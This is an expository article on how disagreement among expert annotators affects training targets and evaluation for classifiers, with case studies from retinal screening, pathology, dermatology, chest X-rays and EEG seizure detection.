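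Some minority votes are merely careless. If one of three annotators clicks at random on a yes-or-no question, about half of the posts that the other two agree on will get a 2–1 vote. The majority label for those posts stays the same, but the soft label drops from 1 to 0.67. One of Ohman and Koufakou's annotators marked emotions in only 184 of the 1,677 sentences and seems to have put little effort into the task. But on those 184 sentences, she agreed with the other two almost as well as they agreed with each other, so the researchers kept her labels and treated her blanks as missing answers. Leaving her out lowered F1 slightly.

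Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement in the two datasets where the researchers looked for it. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words behind their verdicts. Of the pairs in which one annotator chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", 58% had highlighted mostly the same words, and some exactly the same ones. These annotators had evidently read the post but disagreed about when offensive language counts as hateful. With only three votes per post, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot tell whether such differences come from culture or from individual habit.

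Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their annotators 450 hidden comments with a clear answer, and each annotator was right at least 95% of the time. Yet one Moroccan annotator called about a third of all comments sexist, and the other two called more than half sexist. When 96 comments were repeated in later sessions, annotators gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time. If the changes were random slips, each verdict had about a 3.4% chance of being one, and slips would make roughly 10% of clear-cut comments look contested, but 34% of comments were actually contested.

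Repeating questions checks whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers, so it is safer than the more common practice of removing people who often disagree with the rest. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) finds that filters meant to catch spammers often remove annotators who sincerely disagree, which distorts the distribution of labels.

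## Diabetic eye disease: majority, discussion and doctor-by-doctor targets

Bleeding in a diabetic patient's retina is a matter of fact, even if the sexism of a tweet may be purely a matter of opinion. If a doctor misses the bleeding, the patient may lose some sight. Doctors screen for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, by rating a photograph of the back of the eye on a five-grade international scale.

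| Grade | Main findings |
|---|---|
| None | No damage |
| Mild | Only microaneurysms, small red dots where the wall of a capillary bulges |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, such as small haemorrhages, but less than severe |
| Severe | Many haemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, irregular veins in at least two, or abnormal capillaries in at least one |
| Proliferative | New blood vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina |

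Screening programs commonly refer patients graded moderate or worse. If the only finding is one red dot, the grade, and therefore the referral, depends on whether the doctor takes it for a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded a photograph again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. If the two figures are comparable, individual doctors' inconsistency could account for about two thirds of the disagreement between doctors (29.3 of 44.6 percentage points). The rest would come from lasting differences between doctors, such as a lower threshold for calling a case moderate.

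The scale also leaves room for disagreement. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, translated four published grading texts into formal rules and checked them by computer against 1.4 billion combinations of findings. In the 2017 version of the international scale, the mild, moderate and severe grades all require microaneurysms, so an eye with haemorrhages but no microaneurysms has no grade under any reading. Doctors fill such gaps without noticing. The texts can also lead to different referral decisions. Among the eyes in one public dataset for which both the English screening rules and the 2017 scale gave a decision, the two differed for 26.8%, assuming no swelling of the retina, which a color photograph cannot show. Where the texts differed, classifiers matched the one used to label their training data. The choice of text is therefore part of the training target, and adding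 voters who all follow the same text does not remove its influence.

### What the specialists' vote missed

Krause and colleagues measured how much less accurate a majority vote is than a grade reached by discussion, using 1,813 photographs that their three retina specialists graded separately and then adjudicated. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without a discussion. The table compares everyone's grades with the specialists' adjudicated grades. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts for all six doctors together.

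| Graders | Moderate or worse cases caught | Milder cases correctly left unreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Majority of all six | 84.8% | 99.5% |

Voting helped, but the specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210 cases that needed referral (11.9%) and graded 22 of those 25 eyes as healthy. The discussion changed 113 grades and raised 97 of them, so majority labels from this panel would teach a model to underestimate the disease. Doubling the panel to six did not close the gap, although that result depends on how one breaks 3–3 ties.

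At the specialists' individual detection rates, a majority vote of three independent graders would catch about 87% of cases, close to the observed 88.1%. This could suggest that the specialists' mistakes were independent, but the calculation cannot reveal mistakes that all three made, because adjudication does not correct them.

In a later study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) compared a Google model with local graders in Thailand's national screening program. Specialists adjudicated the photographs on which the model and the graders disagreed. By this standard, the model caught 97% of moderate or worse cases and the graders 73%. The specialists also reviewed a random 5% of the photographs on which the two agreed, and rejected the shared verdict on 3.8% of those they reviewed. Extending that rate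 to all the unreviewed photographs lowered the estimates to 86% for the model and 61% for the graders. The model still did better, but the first reference standard had inflated both results.

### Dust, dots and definitions

One of the specialists reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade and recorded the likely reason for each difference. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms in 69 of them. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artifact, in 30 over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, and in 26 over how extensive the damage was. Some of these corrections may reflect the specialists' greater expertise rather than their discussion, since the two grades came from different panels and only the specialists discussed the photographs.

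The artifacts are a real example of the misleading cases in the artificial panel described earlier, because dust or a flaw on a camera's lens can leave the same mark on many photographs. In 33 of the 39 artifact cases, the ophthalmologists' majority grade was too severe.

Discussion also revealed that the specialists were applying different rules. The panel judged macular oedema, a swelling at the center of the retina, from yellow deposits. Some specialists referred patients with deposits up to two optic-disc diameters from the center of vision, although the study's protocol set the limit at one. A vote would have decided each case by whichever rule more specialists used, whereas the panel could notice the mismatch and reassess the affected photographs.

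Corrections can also make labels less severe. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, reviewers adjudicated retinal photographs on which a model's output conflicted with the existing human labels. They overturned 560 of 880 positive labels but only 140 of 2,710 negative ones. The false positives included severely short-sighted eyes, normal-looking retinas and artifacts. Because the reviewers saw only conflicts, these counts do not give error rates for the whole dataset, but they suggest that a trained model can help identify labels worth discussing.

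Discussion cannot settle every disagreement. In *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), glaucoma specialists met and agreed on how to label difficult photographs. Disagreement about whether an eye showed glaucoma damage then fell from 39% to 23%. Some images remained ambiguous, and the researchers went back to a majority vote for the final label.

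### A better model with several possible causes

Krause and colleagues showed that the adjudicated grades differ from the majority vote, but they did not test training a model on the adjudicated grades. They trained their network on 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades, and used the 3,737 adjudicated photographs in the development data only to choose settings such as the learning rate, image resolution and network architecture.

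The researchers compared the new model with its 2016 predecessor using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen eye without the disease, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

| Reference standard | 2016 model | 2016 model, higher resolution | New model |
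|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 has too many possible causes to support the paper's claim that the small adjudicated set produced a significant improvement. The new model used a newer architecture, more than ten times as many training photographs, and images 779 pixels wide instead of 299. It also learned to predict all five grades, whereas the old one predicted only whether to refer the patient. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, that last change alone raised the AUC from 0.956 to 0.971. To isolate the effect of adjudication, the researchers would have needed to choose the settings again using majority grades and compare the two models.

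There is some evidence that the choice of reference grades can affect which image resolution a developer chooses. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when Krause and colleagues scored the model against adjudicated grades, but by less than 0.01 when they scored it against the majority. At the old resolution, a microaneurysm could occupy a single pixel or less. If the majority overlooked a microaneurysm and a higher-resolution model found it, scoring against the majority would count the correct detection as a false positive. A developer relying on that score might have decided that the higher resolution did not justify the extra computation. For moderate or worse disease, however, the same change raised the AUC more against the majority (0.026) than against the adjudicated grades (0.018).

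Krause and colleagues list training on adjudicated grades as future work. Such an experiment would have to train the same network on the same photographs with each kind of label, and test both models on a separate adjudicated set.

### One output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues instead asked whether training should take into account which doctor gave each grade. They wanted a network that would outperform the doctors who labeled its training data, and they had shown that this was possible with deliberately mislabeled digits. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded their 126,522 training photographs, and each typically saw only a small fraction of the set.

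The network, Inception-v3, turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers. In the ordinary version, one output layer converts these numbers into probabilities for the five grades. Its target is the soft label, the average opinion of the doctors who graded the photograph. In the doctor-by-doctor version, the same 2,048 numbers feed 31 output layers, one for each of the 30 doctors who graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others combined. For a new photograph, the model averages the predictions of all 31.

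This design is meant to give the network more information than a soft label does. When five doctors split 3–2, the soft label is the same whichever two dissent. There are ten possible pairs of dissenters, so the named verdicts can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of additional information. To predict who will dissent, the network has to represent the features that different doctors respond to. Guan and colleagues expected this to improve predictions on new photographs as long as the extra layers did not add too many parameters (each layer has about 10,000).

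Training with the doctors' names also helps when each photograph has only a few graders. Two similar eyes can then get contradictory soft labels just because a strict doctor graded one and a lenient doctor graded the other. A model trained without the names can only treat the contradiction as noise.

A second training phase learns how much weight each doctor's output should get. The researchers freeze the network and its 31 outputs, then adjust the weights wⱼ so that the combination

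q = Σⱼ wⱼqⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, over the doctors j who did not grade the photograph,

comes as close as possible in cross-entropy to the average verdict of the doctors who did. If only Adler and Dahl graded a photograph, the other 29 outputs together have to predict their average. A doctor's output gains weight if it is accurate, and also if its errors differ from everyone else's and so cancel some of them. These weights reward agreement with colleagues, however. If nearly all the doctors share a mistake, the weighting has no information with which to correct it.

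Guan and colleagues tested each version on 3,547 photographs with adjudicated grades and averaged the results over ten training runs. They trained the models without grades from any doctor who had also graded test photographs. This excluded their most expert graders but kept the model from learning the test panel's habits.

| Training method | Error, five grades | Error, referral or not | Specificity at 97% sensitivity |
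|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion (soft label) | 23.83% | 9.92% | 79.60% |
| Labels from a reliability model | 23.74% | 10.12% | 79.97% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% | 81.81% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% | 82.69% |
| Learned weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% | 9.12% | 82.46% |

The last column gives the share of eyes without referable disease that the model does not refer when its threshold is set to catch 97% of eyes with referable disease.

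Separate outputs with learned weights got about 115 more of the 3,547 grades right than the soft label did. The gain on the referral decision was smaller, about 30 photographs, because many of the corrected grades were on the same side of the referral threshold as the wrong grades they replaced. The reliability model, which resembles the Dawid-Skene method, also used the doctors' names, but only to estimate the correct label before training, and it gained almost nothing. In this experiment, the names helped much more when the network was trained to predict each doctor's grades.

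Training the ordinary network on all five grades instead of a yes-or-no referral label was a simpler change to the target, and it had a larger effect on referrals. It reduced referral error from 11.27% to 9.92% and raised specificity at 97% sensitivity from 63.12% to 79.60%. Merging the grades before training discarded more useful information than averaging across doctors did.

No version in the study trained on majority labels, so the results cannot show how much discarding the doctors' disagreement would have hurt performance. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from knowing which doctor gave each verdict. Averaging 31 outputs may steady a prediction even if the outputs do not correspond to real doctors, and weighting them equally stops the doctors who graded the most images from dominating the average. Training the same 31-output network with the doctors' names shuffled randomly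 among the verdicts would have separated these effects from what the network learned about individual doctors.

### Other scans, with the targets side by side

The most direct recent comparison with majority labels concerns growths in the colon. Hong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *RaLMPH*, had six pathologists each assign probabilities to seven diagnoses on 698 tissue slides. They trained two kinds of network on the majority's answer, on the average of the six distributions, and on each pathologist's labels separately. In the last case, they averaged the six resulting models. They tested the networks on another 684 slides on which experts had agreed on one diagnosis.

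| Training method | Accuracy, TransMIL | Accuracy, DTFD-MIL | AUC, TransMIL | AUC, DTFD-MIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 61.6% | 66.5% | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Soft label | 61.9% | 69.7% | 0.933 | 0.913 |
| One model per pathologist | 61.7% | 68.0% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| GLAD | 61.3% | 70.8% | 0.887 | 0.890 |
| RaLMPH | 62.7% | 71.8% | 0.941 | 0.913 |

RaLMPH, the researchers' own method, moves a disputed slide's soft label towards the labels of similar slides, giving more weight to pathologists who tend to agree with their colleagues on those slides. It had the highest accuracy with both networks. Among the three simpler targets, the majority label came last in every column, but the accuracy of each varied by two to four points, so the differences are weak evidence. Hong and colleagues did not report calibration. When they removed some of the pathologists, the set of separate models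 lost accuracy, while the models trained on majority and soft labels kept theirs. Guan and colleagues' shared network may lose less accuracy in that situation, because most of its weights are trained on all the doctors' verdicts.

On a public set of breast-tissue slides, the order reversed for one network, which reached 51.2% accuracy with majority labels and 47.8% with soft labels. But the six experts were simulated, and the simulation gave most of each expert's probability to the correct diagnosis. The majority label was therefore almost always right, which is rarely true of real panels, and the soft label mainly added noise.

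Soft labels had a far larger advantage in a prostate cancer study where majority voting often produced no usable label. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) had three pathologists outline and name tissue features on each of 1,015 images, and trained a network to name the feature at every pixel. They grouped the network's predictions into the three patterns used to grade how aggressive a tumor is, then measured overlap with the pathologists' annotations on a scale from 0 to 1, weighting rare and common patterns equally. With cross-entropy training, the overlap was 0.625 for soft labels and 0.168 for majority labels.

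No feature had a unique majority in 13.6% of the tissue pixels, so the majority-trained network was trained without those pixels. Majority voting also removed almost all examples of some rare features from the training data. For the four most disputed features, 88% to 95% of the pixels that anyone marked were marked by only one pathologist. When the researchers trained directly on the three broad patterns, 97.5% of pixels had a majority, and majority and soft labels performed about equally well. Soft labels kept the minority's marks, but the model trained on them still hardly ever ranked the rarest features as most likely, including comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells that matters for judging risk.

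Neither of these tissue studies uses the order of the grades, although calling a mild case proliferative is a worse mistake than calling it moderate. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (Matton, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) builds the order into the soft label. Its network grades damage to the vocal folds as none, mild, moderate or severe by making three yes-or-no predictions: whether the damage is worse than none, worse than mild, and worse than moderate. If two surgeons say moderate and one says severe, the targets are 1, 1 and 1/3.

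The dataset had only 214 images, 151 of them with ratings from three surgeons. The best method using majority labels matched the majority on 79% of images and the new method matched it on 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Calibration error fell from 0.16 to 0.10, but Matton and colleagues calculated it from the surgeons' vote shares, so the improvement is in calibration to the votes. Softening the majority label by a fixed rule that gave neighboring grades some probability did not produce the same benefit. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) found that keeping raters separate can also improve calibration. Combining one detector per rater gave better-calibrated predictions than combining detectors trained on mixed labels, with no loss of accuracy, though the study had only two raters and a small dataset.

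*Data-Centric Label Smoothing for Explainable Glaucoma Screening from Eye Fundus Images* (Galdran and González Ballester, 2024) compares training targets for retinal photographs when a more senior doctor has settled disagreements. Two graders judged each of 113,893 photographs, and a glaucoma specialist decided when they differed. The researchers compared the final yes-or-no label with ordinary label smoothing and with a version that reflected the graders' disagreement. In that version, for example, if the specialist sided with a grader who had said yes, the target became 0.85 instead of 1.

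With the threshold set to clear 95% of healthy eyes, the networks caught an average of 93.0% of glaucoma cases with the final labels, 92.2% with ordinary smoothing and 93.3% with the dispute-based labels. The 0.3-point advantage over the final labels is small, and one of the five training runs went the other way. The difference was larger for ten individual signs of glaucoma, on which no specialist had settled the graders' disagreements. The network got 22.3% of signs wrong when trained only on undisputed or specialist-backed labels, 17.8% with ordinary smoothing and 14.7% with the dispute-based labels. Both smoothing methods also trained on disputed labels that the first method discarded, which explains part of their improvement over it. Because they used the same data, the three-point gap between them is better evidence that recording which labels the graders disputed helps.

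## Skin conditions: test answers drawn from a divided panel

Doctors rarely confirm a rash with a laboratory test, so researchers who build a model for skin conditions usually take both the training labels and the test answers from dermatologists. Their disagreement therefore affects the model's score as well as its training. If three dermatologists name three different conditions, someone has to decide which one counts as correct, and that decision can determine whether the model's answer is marked right or wrong.

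### Pooling ranked lists

*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes an early Google system that recognizes 26 common conditions from one to six photographs and a medical history. The cases came from a service through which 17 clinics in two US states sent photographs to dermatologists. The researchers used 14,021 cases for development and 3,756 later ones for testing. Between 1 and 29 dermatologists reviewed each development case, and three reviewed each test case.

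Each dermatologist gave a ranked list of likely diagnoses, usually up to three. The full list can matter more than the top answer, because a doctor who thinks a mark is probably a harmless mole but cannot exclude melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may order a biopsy. To pool the lists, the researchers gave a first choice one vote, a second choice half a vote and a third choice a third of a vote. They then divided each condition's total by the sum of all the votes and trained the network on the resulting soft label with cross-entropy.

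*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) includes a case that shows how much can depend on this arithmetic. Six dermatologists judged the same photograph.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanoma, ordinary mole, bruising (tied) | |
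| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma, skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

If tied conditions split the vote for their rank, haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, gets 0.33 of the total and melanoma gets 0.27. But this rule gives longer lists more weight. Dermatologist 5, who named only melanoma, contributes one vote, while dermatologist 1 contributes 1.83. Giving every dermatologist the same total weight would put melanoma ahead, by 0.32 to 0.30, and change the "correct" answer from a harmless growth to a cancer.

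Liu and colleagues trained their system on the whole pooled list, but their main score counted an answer as correct only if it matched the condition at the top of the test panel's list. The system was right by this standard in 71% of cases. On a subset of 963 cases, it scored 67%, compared with 63% for dermatologists who had not helped set the answers and 45% for primary care doctors.

The comparison with dermatologists favors the system because its training target was a pooled list like the one used for scoring, whereas each dermatologist gave a personal opinion. A fairer test would score the system and one dermatologist against the rest of the panel, which requires knowing which dermatologist gave each diagnosis. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) attempts such a test with SCIN, a public set of photographs taken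 by patients, but the released data merge three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list without names. The researchers had to infer where each dermatologist's list began from rises in the stated confidence.

### How secure is the top answer?

Stutz and colleagues treat the pooled shares as an estimate of what dermatologists think. They draw many alternative sets of shares that are compatible with the panel's lists and record which condition comes top in each draw. Their "annotation certainty" is the proportion of draws in which the most frequent winner comes top. One version uses a Dirichlet distribution,

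λ ~ Dirichlet(γ · λ̂)

where λ̂ stands for the pooled shares and γ, the reliability, sets how many votes' worth of evidence the panel provides. For the eye doctors' 3–2 vote, γ = 5 treats each doctor as one independent vote and gives a certainty of 0.69. Raising γ to 50 gives 0.92. As γ grows without limit, the certainty approaches 1, which is what a majority label takes for granted. Nothing in the data determines the right γ, so the researchers report results for a range of values. They also try a Plackett–Luce model, in which a dermatologist picks conditions one at a time, without repeats, with probabilities that follow the shares.

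A high certainty means only that it is clear which answer dermatologists in general prefer. If a thousand of them split 600 to 400, the certainty is practically 1, even though the case is still disputed and the 600 may be wrong.

The researchers applied this to skin photographs with 419 possible conditions. Papers with Code's *Dermatology ddx dataset* (2024) lists 1,947 cases in the data they released. At medium reliability, the certainty of the top diagnosis was well below 1 in at least a quarter of the cases. On CIFAR-10H, by comparison, only 178 of the 10,000 photographs had a certainty below 0.99.

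To see how this affected measured accuracy, they checked how often a model's three best guesses included the top condition in each of 1,000 draws. The result differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favorable draws, even though the model and photographs stayed the same. Average accuracy also fell as they placed less trust in the panel. Scoring against a single fixed answer typically gave higher accuracy.

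In the six-dermatologist case, two models included haemangioma in their three guesses, so both were right if haemangioma was the fixed answer. The one that left out melanoma was right in 70% of the Plackett–Luce draws and 52% of the Dirichlet draws, while the one that listed both conditions was right in at least 99% of each.

The four-point range leaves out some sources of error. Each draw picks the answer to each disputed case independently, so gains and losses largely cancel over the test set. Redrawing from the same lists cannot reveal an error that most dermatologists share, such as mistaking a certain kind of melanoma for a mole.

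Stricter scoring had a larger effect. When a model's top two or three conditions had to match the panel's, scores dropped sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. All four had trained on pooled soft labels, so the study does not compare training targets.

Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk raised the average certainty but left many cases unresolved. A figure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" is therefore hard to interpret, because the panel often disagrees about which cases are high-risk. Two dermatologists who informally reviewed some of the least certain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and little of it to mistakes. More opinions on the same photographs would probably not resolve the disagreement.

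### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

A model can also return several diagnoses when it is unsure. Conformal prediction converts a classifier's probabilities into sets of answers that contain the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. It uses n labeled calibration cases that played no part in training:

1. For each calibration case, record the probability that the model gives to the labeled answer.
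2. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest and take the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold. Here α is the permitted miss rate, so with 99 cases and α = 0.1 the threshold is the tenth lowest.
3. For a new case, return every answer whose probability reaches the threshold.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, if the calibration cases and the new case are interchangeable, as they are when drawn at random from the same source. A poor classifier needs larger sets. But the calibration labels determine which answer counts as correct. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that calibrating on majority labels guarantees only that the sets contain the majority's answer.

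Suppose half of all photographs are clear: every dermatologist says acne, and the model gives acne a probability of 0.98. On the other half, 60% of dermatologists say eczema, 30% psoriasis and 10% ringworm, and the model's probabilities match these shares exactly. A developer uses 99 cases, about half of each kind, to calibrate for 90% coverage.

| Calibration labels | Threshold | Set for a split photograph | Majority labels covered | Individual verdicts covered |
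|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.60 | Eczema | 100% | 80% |
| One verdict drawn at random | 0.30 | Eczema, psoriasis | 100% | 95% |

With majority labels, every split photograph is labeled eczema, so no calibration score is below 0.60 and the sets for these photographs leave out psoriasis. They miss 40% of the verdicts on split photographs, or 20% of all verdicts, which is twice the permitted rate. The model's probabilities are perfect, so the shortfall comes entirely from the labels. With one verdict drawn per case, about five scores are 0.10 and fifteen are 0.30. The tenth lowest score is therefore 0.30, so the set includes psoriasis.

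On the real skin data, Stutz and colleagues calibrated for 72% coverage using the panel's top answers. Coverage of the experts' pooled opinions fell short of that target by 10% on average. Drawing the calibration labels in proportion to each condition's share of the pooled opinions eliminated the shortfall.

This repair is similar to the sampled votes that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used for training. One draw per case keeps the full guarantee, but the threshold then depends on which labels happen to be drawn. Several draws per case make the threshold more stable, but ten labels for one photograph are not equivalent to ten new patients, so the provable coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% in the example. In the experiments, actual coverage stayed close to the original target. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a different statistic to restore the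 full 1 − α guarantee with several draws.

Even then, the guarantee applies to dermatologists' verdicts rather than the true diagnosis, which the calibration data never include. It also holds only on average over all cases. In the example, the larger sets cover every verdict on clear photographs but only 90% of the verdicts on split ones.

### Rankings that depend on the labels

A developer who has to choose between models may care less about the exact score than about which model comes first. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, tested whether keeping the disagreement changes the order. They trained a simple classifier on features from each of four standard image networks and compared the four on thirteen tasks, three involving skin lesions and ten involving chest X-rays. (Students, not dermatologists, had rated the skin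 lesions.)

They calculated the AUC once with yes-or-no majority labels and once with soft labels, which count an image with two positive votes out of three as two thirds of a positive example and one third of a negative one. By their figures, the leading network differed between the two kinds of label on four of the thirteen tasks. For detecting a collapsed lung in one X-ray collection, EfficientNet led VGG-16 by 0.958 to 0.928 with majority labels but trailed it by 0.903 to 0.924 with soft labels.

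Other changes in rank were between models that were nearly tied. Among ten models from a public leaderboard, the best at detecting an enlarged heart dropped to sixth place with soft labels, but all ten had soft AUCs between 0.822 and 0.836. The drop mostly reflects how close the models are, so it is a weak guide to which one to use.

Lionetti and colleagues also resampled the raters' verdicts 1,000 times to see how much the rankings varied. Soft AUC gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary AUC on three of nine tasks. The soft version of average precision, a related measure that concentrates on the positive cases, was more stable than the ordinary version on eight of nine. They did not vary the training target, and they note that evidence has yet to be collected on whether training with uncertainty improves soft scores. AUC would be an incomplete test of that because it depends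 only on how a model ranks cases, not on whether its confidence is realistic.

### Skill disappears on split cases

Disputed cases can also hide real differences in ability. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues use a biased coin to explain this in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026). If 60% of experts give the majority's answer on each case, another expert who votes like them has an expected accuracy of 60%. That expert's chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such cases is about one in 60,000. If 90% of experts agree on each case, the chance rises to 99%.

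They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. A majority vote among five radiologists set the answers, and three other radiologists, three of Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took the test. The table shows the accuracy of the radiologists and of Gemini 3 at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Vote of the reference panel | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
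| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The gap between the model and a radiologist is 5 points on the most divided X-rays, those with 3–2 votes, and 26 on the unanimous ones. A test made up mainly of 3–2 votes would have made the model look almost as good as a radiologist. Across the findings, Gemini 2.5 also looked better than its successor, Gemini 3, on the 3–2 cases but worse on the unanimous ones.

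Some individual results are fragile. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists' F1 on unanimous X-rays was 0.70 and Gemini 3's was 0.35, but only about six of those X-rays were positive.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports results for clinic cases on which a panel of three dermatologists agreed unanimously 30% of the time and disagreed completely 41% of the time. On the unanimous cases, the dermatologists being tested included the reference answer in their top three diagnoses 92% of the time, and the AI system did so 82% of the time. Both scored 75% when two panel members agreed. When all three differed, the tested dermatologists scored 62% and the AI system 63%.

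Elangovan and colleagues go too far, though, in extending the coin model to any classifier. The coin model describes someone who votes like a member of the panel, whereas a classifier can learn to give the most common answer every time. On the eye photographs where each doctor has a 0.6 probability of saying yes, a classifier that always outputs yes matches the majority of five doctors 68% of the time, while another doctor from the same pool matches it only 54% of the time. The classifier does better because it predicts the vote well, but it may or may not be better at recognizing the disease.

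### A reference that favors neither target

The choice of reference answer can determine in advance which training target scores better. Suppose five dermatologists look at a rash. Two list psoriasis first and eczema second. One lists only eczema. Of the other two, one lists ringworm first and the other lichen planus, and both list eczema second. Psoriasis has the most first choices, so it becomes the majority label. If the ranked lists are pooled with each second choice counting as half a vote, eczema gets three votes and psoriasis two, which gives eczema the largest share of the soft label.

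On such cases, a model trained on majority labels will tend to answer psoriasis, and one trained on the pooled lists will tend to answer eczema. Scoring against first choices favors the majority-trained model, and scoring against the pooled list favors the other, in both cases without any evidence about what the patient has. Measures of confidence have this problem even when both models give the same answer, as the sentence pairs showed.

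Testing only on unanimous cases avoids the conflict over which label to test against, because the majority label and the soft label are identical for these cases. But it would discard about 70% of Rikhye's clinic cases, including those where the choice of target matters most, and a unanimous panel can still be wrong. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which at least shows whether one target's advantage comes from clear or disputed cases.

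A neutral comparison needs test answers derived from neither training target, such as a biopsy or the adjudicated grades that Guan and colleagues used to test their eye models. But doctors seldom biopsy rashes, and pathologists also disagree. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases from three Spanish hospitals in which agreement between pathologists was about halfway between chance and perfect.

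## Brain waves and sleep stages: predicting the experts' vote counts

When specialists disagree on the right label, researchers can train a model to predict how the specialists' votes split. They have done this for finding harmful activity in brain recordings and for dividing a night's sleep into stages. In both tasks, a specialist chooses one label from a short list for a few seconds of electrical signal, and a colleague often chooses another.

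### Six patterns in ten seconds

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it to monitor critically ill patients for seizures and for similar patterns that can also harm the brain. Jin Jing, Brandon Westover and their colleagues asked specialists to sort ten-second segments of EEG into six categories:

- seizure
- lateralized periodic discharges, which are sharp waves recurring at regular intervals on one side of the brain
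- generalized periodic discharges, the same pattern on both sides
- lateralized rhythmic delta activity, which consists of slow, regular waves on one side
- generalized rhythmic delta activity, the same on both sides
- other

The specialists labeled 50,697 segments from 2,711 patients. *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues) reports that two experts gave a segment the same label 52% of the time, and one expert matched the group's consensus 65% of the time. The paper attributes most of this disagreement to different thresholds rather than different skill. A single curve relating hits to false alarms explained about 95% of the variation between experts, who were mostly at different points along it.

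Suppose all the experts would rank the segments in the same order, from least to most like a seizure, but have different thresholds for voting "seizure". The share of seizure votes then shows how far up the ranking a segment lies, while the majority label shows only whether it lies above the middle expert's threshold.

The researchers nevertheless trained their network, SPaRCNet, mainly on majority labels. *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023), a supplement to their main paper, describes the procedure. They first trained a network on segments with at least ten expert votes, which earlier work suggested were needed for a stable consensus. (Leaving out one expert still changed 4.7% of the consensus labels.) They then used this network to place all the segments on a map, with similar ones close together. For each of 20 experts,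 they filled in the missing verdicts by copying that expert's label from the nearest segment the expert had judged. They added up the real and copied verdicts to make soft labels. They trained a second network on the segments that had fewer votes or votes from less expert raters, using both the segments' own labels and the soft labels, and finished its training on the segments with ten or more expert votes.

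They chose majority labels for the experts' real votes because they defined the correct answer as the consensus. They did not test soft labels in their place.

In *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) conclude that SPaRCNet matches or exceeds most experts in both discrimination and calibration, but their discrimination figures are weaker than that. They counted the network as beating an expert if it could detect more cases of a pattern at the same false alarm rate. By this test, it beat more than half of the 20 experts on only two of the six categories, the two kinds of rhythmic delta activity. On lateralized periodic discharges, it beat only 20%.

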